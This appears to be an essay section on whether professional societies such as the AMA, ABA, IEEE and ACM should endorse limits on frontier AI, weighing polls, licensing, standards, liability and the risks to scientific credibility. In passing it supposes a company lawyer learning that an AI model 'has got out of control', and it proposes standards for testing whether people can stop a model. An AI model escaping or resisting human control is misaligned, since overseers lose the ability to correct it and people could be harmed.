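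The American public may not need much persuading. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of 2,000 US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. When asked who should decide on its development, respondents favoured international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

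FLI campaigns for limits, but a poll from a very different source also found public trust in scientists. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) accompanied a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. It found that 54% of adults had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, and 34% had none at all in the heads of AI companies.

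An endorsement's effect on the public may depend a good deal on whether the society is independent of the AI field. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that US adults rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 out of 5, against 3.56 for scientists in general. AAAI knows more about AI than a medical association or most members of a national academy do, but the public might find it less convincing.

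A real incident may persuade people better than any endorser. In July 2026 the consultancy Engagious told focus groups that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August it replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which persuaded both groups. The comparison is rough, because the consultancy published no figures and changed other parts of the script. But a society would probably do better to explain the break-in to the public than to rely on its reputation.

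### Giving legislators cover

A legislator who already wants to limit frontier AI has to defend the vote to colleagues, donors and voters. Saying that the AMA asked for the limit is a much better defence than saying a campaign group did. A society's staff can also testify and suggest amendments, but they can't make a legislator want the limit. Even the AMA loses big fights, as it did when Congress created Medicare in 1965 despite its fierce opposition.

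*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US regulators, describes the AI industry as having an enormous advantage over other commenters in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. One resolution would hardly change that. A society might do more good by helping officials judge evidence. Preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) rose from 5% of the research cited in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024, according to research the study cites. A society's expert members can assess these papers for officials who may have no way to tell which are sound.

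The study also uses political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between experts who widen the range of options decision makers have and experts who narrow it. A level 4 text widens the range because it would give governments a power they lack, while a level 5 text narrows it to one option. A body known for neutral advice could therefore adopt a level 4 text and remain fairly useful to both sides, although opponents of any slowdown would not regard the request as neutral.

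### Changing what members do at work

A society's power over its members' work depends mostly on whether they need a licence.

| Occupation | Who can stop somebody practising in the US | What the society contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | State medical boards | The AMA's code of ethics |
| Lawyers | State courts, sometimes through a compulsory bar | The ABA's model rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form |
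| Engineers | State boards, though many engineers in industry need no licence | Codes of ethics and technical advice |
| AI developers | Nobody | The ACM's code of ethics, and expulsion from the ACM |

The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but the member can keep working as before. The US body that writes engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Around 1999, the ACM had opposed licensing software engineers because it thought the field was too immature.

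Congress or a state could still require a licence to lead a frontier training run, and the ACM could help write the exam. That would keep out incompetent people but would not stop those who passed from building something dangerous. A licence for each training run, with conditions attached, would be much closer to what campaigners want.

Medical and legal regulators have real power, but the people they regulate almost never train AI models. The lawyers who advise AI companies are a partial exception. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer may reveal a client's confidential information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The ABA's ethics committee could explain how that rule applies when a company's lawyer learns that a model has got out of control. Such an opinion would not itself limit AI development, but outsiders might hear about a dangerous incident sooner.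 The committee could issue it without a vote of the ABA's house of delegates.

For most computing researchers, the effect would be social. An engineer who objects to a project has a stronger case with a society's written position behind the objection, though the employer may still fire the engineer. Societies also control their own conferences and journals. AAAI could require anyone who submits a paper on automated AI research to explain how they kept the system under control. Academics would mostly comply because they need publications, but a company could avoid the requirement by putting the paper on its own website.

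### Shaping standards and liability

An IEEE standard could require a developer to test whether people can stop a model, keep records of what the model does, report incidents and delay the next stage of training until the model passes. But it would bind only developers who choose to follow it or have to because of a contract or law. The IEEE can't impose a ceiling on training for the whole industry.

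Governments can turn a technical standard into law. The IEEE publishes the National Electrical Safety Code, a set of rules for power and communication lines, and most US states require utilities to follow it. If Congress wanted to make companies prove that they control their models, a finished standard would save it years of technical work. Writing one may be the IEEE's most useful contribution, and it could start without endorsing a limit. But a standard often takes several years to write, and AI systems change a great deal in that time.

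Courts can also use professional standards in negligence cases, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A defendant can be negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them either. Somebody harmed by an AI system could similarly argue that the developer was negligent because it ignored precautions that the IEEE or the ACM had recommended.

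A developer could use a weak standard in the same way, as evidence that it had been careful enough. Campaigners who want a society to write a standard quickly therefore risk getting one that is worse than none.

### The risk to public trust

Scientists who dislike advocacy worry that the public may stop believing a scientist who campaigns and that other scientists may doubt the campaigner's research, according to *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists.

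The experiments mostly concern the public, and their results are fairly reassuring about ordinary policy advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment, published in 2017 by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which 1,235 Americans read about a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post attributed to him. Some versions of the post only reported evidence, and others called for action. Calling for limits on emissions from coal power plants did not noticeably hurt his credibility. Calling for more nuclear power plants did, though Eos reported that the loss was slight.

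A member of Kotcher's team wrote in The Conversation that the team had not tested openly partisan statements, and that scientists should be more careful when they promote unpopular policies. By that measure, a pause on AI is a fairly safe request, since most Americans polled by FLI said they would support one. But Wilson was one person writing a single post, and, as Eos noted, people might have reacted differently to a professional society.

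The effect on a scientist's credibility seems to depend more on the proposal than on the act of advocacy. For *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues tested several topics on 2,453 US adults. In their corrected figures (2019), a scientist lost credibility by backing a controversial flu policy but gained some by backing a controversial severe weather policy.

More confrontational behaviour damages credibility slightly more. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 491 and 636 Americans. People thought a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians was slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. A scientist who engaged in civil disobedience also lowered trust in the whole field. The gains from protest may be just as small. *Out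 of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found, in a sample of 2,856, that a scientist's support for a protest against oil and gas drilling did not reduce public support for drilling. An ABA resolution is much less confrontational than either kind of activism.

#### What happened when Nature endorsed a candidate

The worst result comes from a study of an election endorsement, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half of them read that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

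Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. When Zhang offered them articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23% of those who had heard about the endorsement asked for Nature's, compared with 37% of those who had not. The news also lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations. It raised Biden supporters' trust in Nature's knowledge only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anybody's view of either candidate.

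This experiment is the most worrying one for a medical association, because the AMA needs conservative patients to believe it about vaccines as well as AI. But a limit on AI is a policy rather than a candidate, and views on AI do not yet divide Americans in the same way. Walter and colleagues found that liberals' and conservatives' views of AI science differed by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate science in 2023. In seven countries, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), political ideology did not shape support for regulating AI.

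President Trump has rejected international control of AI, and if his opponents make limits a campaign issue, a society's endorsement may quickly start to look like support for a party. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that trust in scientists already differs by party. Zhang's results suggest that a society with a neutral reputation has more to lose, since trust fell two to three times as far among Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to endorse anybody. A society that wants to support limits would therefore be wise to do so between elections and to find sponsors from both parties.

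### Members, money and governments

Some members would probably resign. After the American Physical Society called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible", the physicist Harold Lewis left in 2010 and the Nobel laureate Ivar Giaever in 2011. Both resignations made the news, but no mass departure followed.

Other members may stay and object that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risk, and reading headlines about catastrophic risk did not reduce that worry. A society's policy staff have limited time, though, and the experiments do not address that.

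Sponsors could be a bigger problem for computing societies than for the AMA or the ABA. AI companies pay for prizes, conference events and student travel. They would be more likely to withdraw the money over a call to suspend their training runs than over a request for better verification. A society could reduce the risk by finding other sponsors before the vote.

Governments can retaliate too. In April 2025, during a wider dispute between the ABA and the Trump administration, the US Justice Department cancelled about $3 million in grants that the ABA used to train lawyers who help victims of domestic violence. A federal judge blocked the cancellation the next month, finding that the ABA would probably be able to show that the department had punished it for its speech. The law therefore offers some protection, but only to societies that can afford to sue. The National Academies are more exposed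 than the ABA because federal agencies pay for many of their studies and can stop commissioning new ones.

An international society also has to consider its members abroad. If the IEEE asked for limits so that the United States could stay ahead of China, its Chinese members would have good reason to leave.

### The cost of silence

Staying silent also carries risks, though they are harder to measure. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* argues that scientists might risk their credibility just as much by failing to speak up about a threat they judge to be extreme. This is a plausible argument, not an experimental result. If an AI system caused a disaster, people would ask what the experts' societies had known, and protecting a reputation for neutrality would be a poor reason for having stayed silent.

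*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, reports that in most countries a majority want scientists to engage more in society and policymaking. Americans are more divided. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

A society can also lose members by staying silent. In 2007 the president of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists wrote that some members had resigned, and others were threatening to, because the association still doubted that people were changing the climate. It softened its position that year. Computing societies could face similar pressure if many younger researchers come to think that AI is moving too fast.

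A society's silence about limits isn't always neutral. IEEE-USA already asks the US government to invest more in AI, so unless it also asks for the means to slow frontier development, Congress hears only one side of the question from it.

A society can also speak too soon. If it predicts a catastrophe that does not happen, fewer people will believe its next warning, even if the precautions it asked for prevented the catastrophe. It can partly protect itself by saying how uncertain it is and what evidence would change its mind. That is easier with a level 4 request than with a prediction of disaster.
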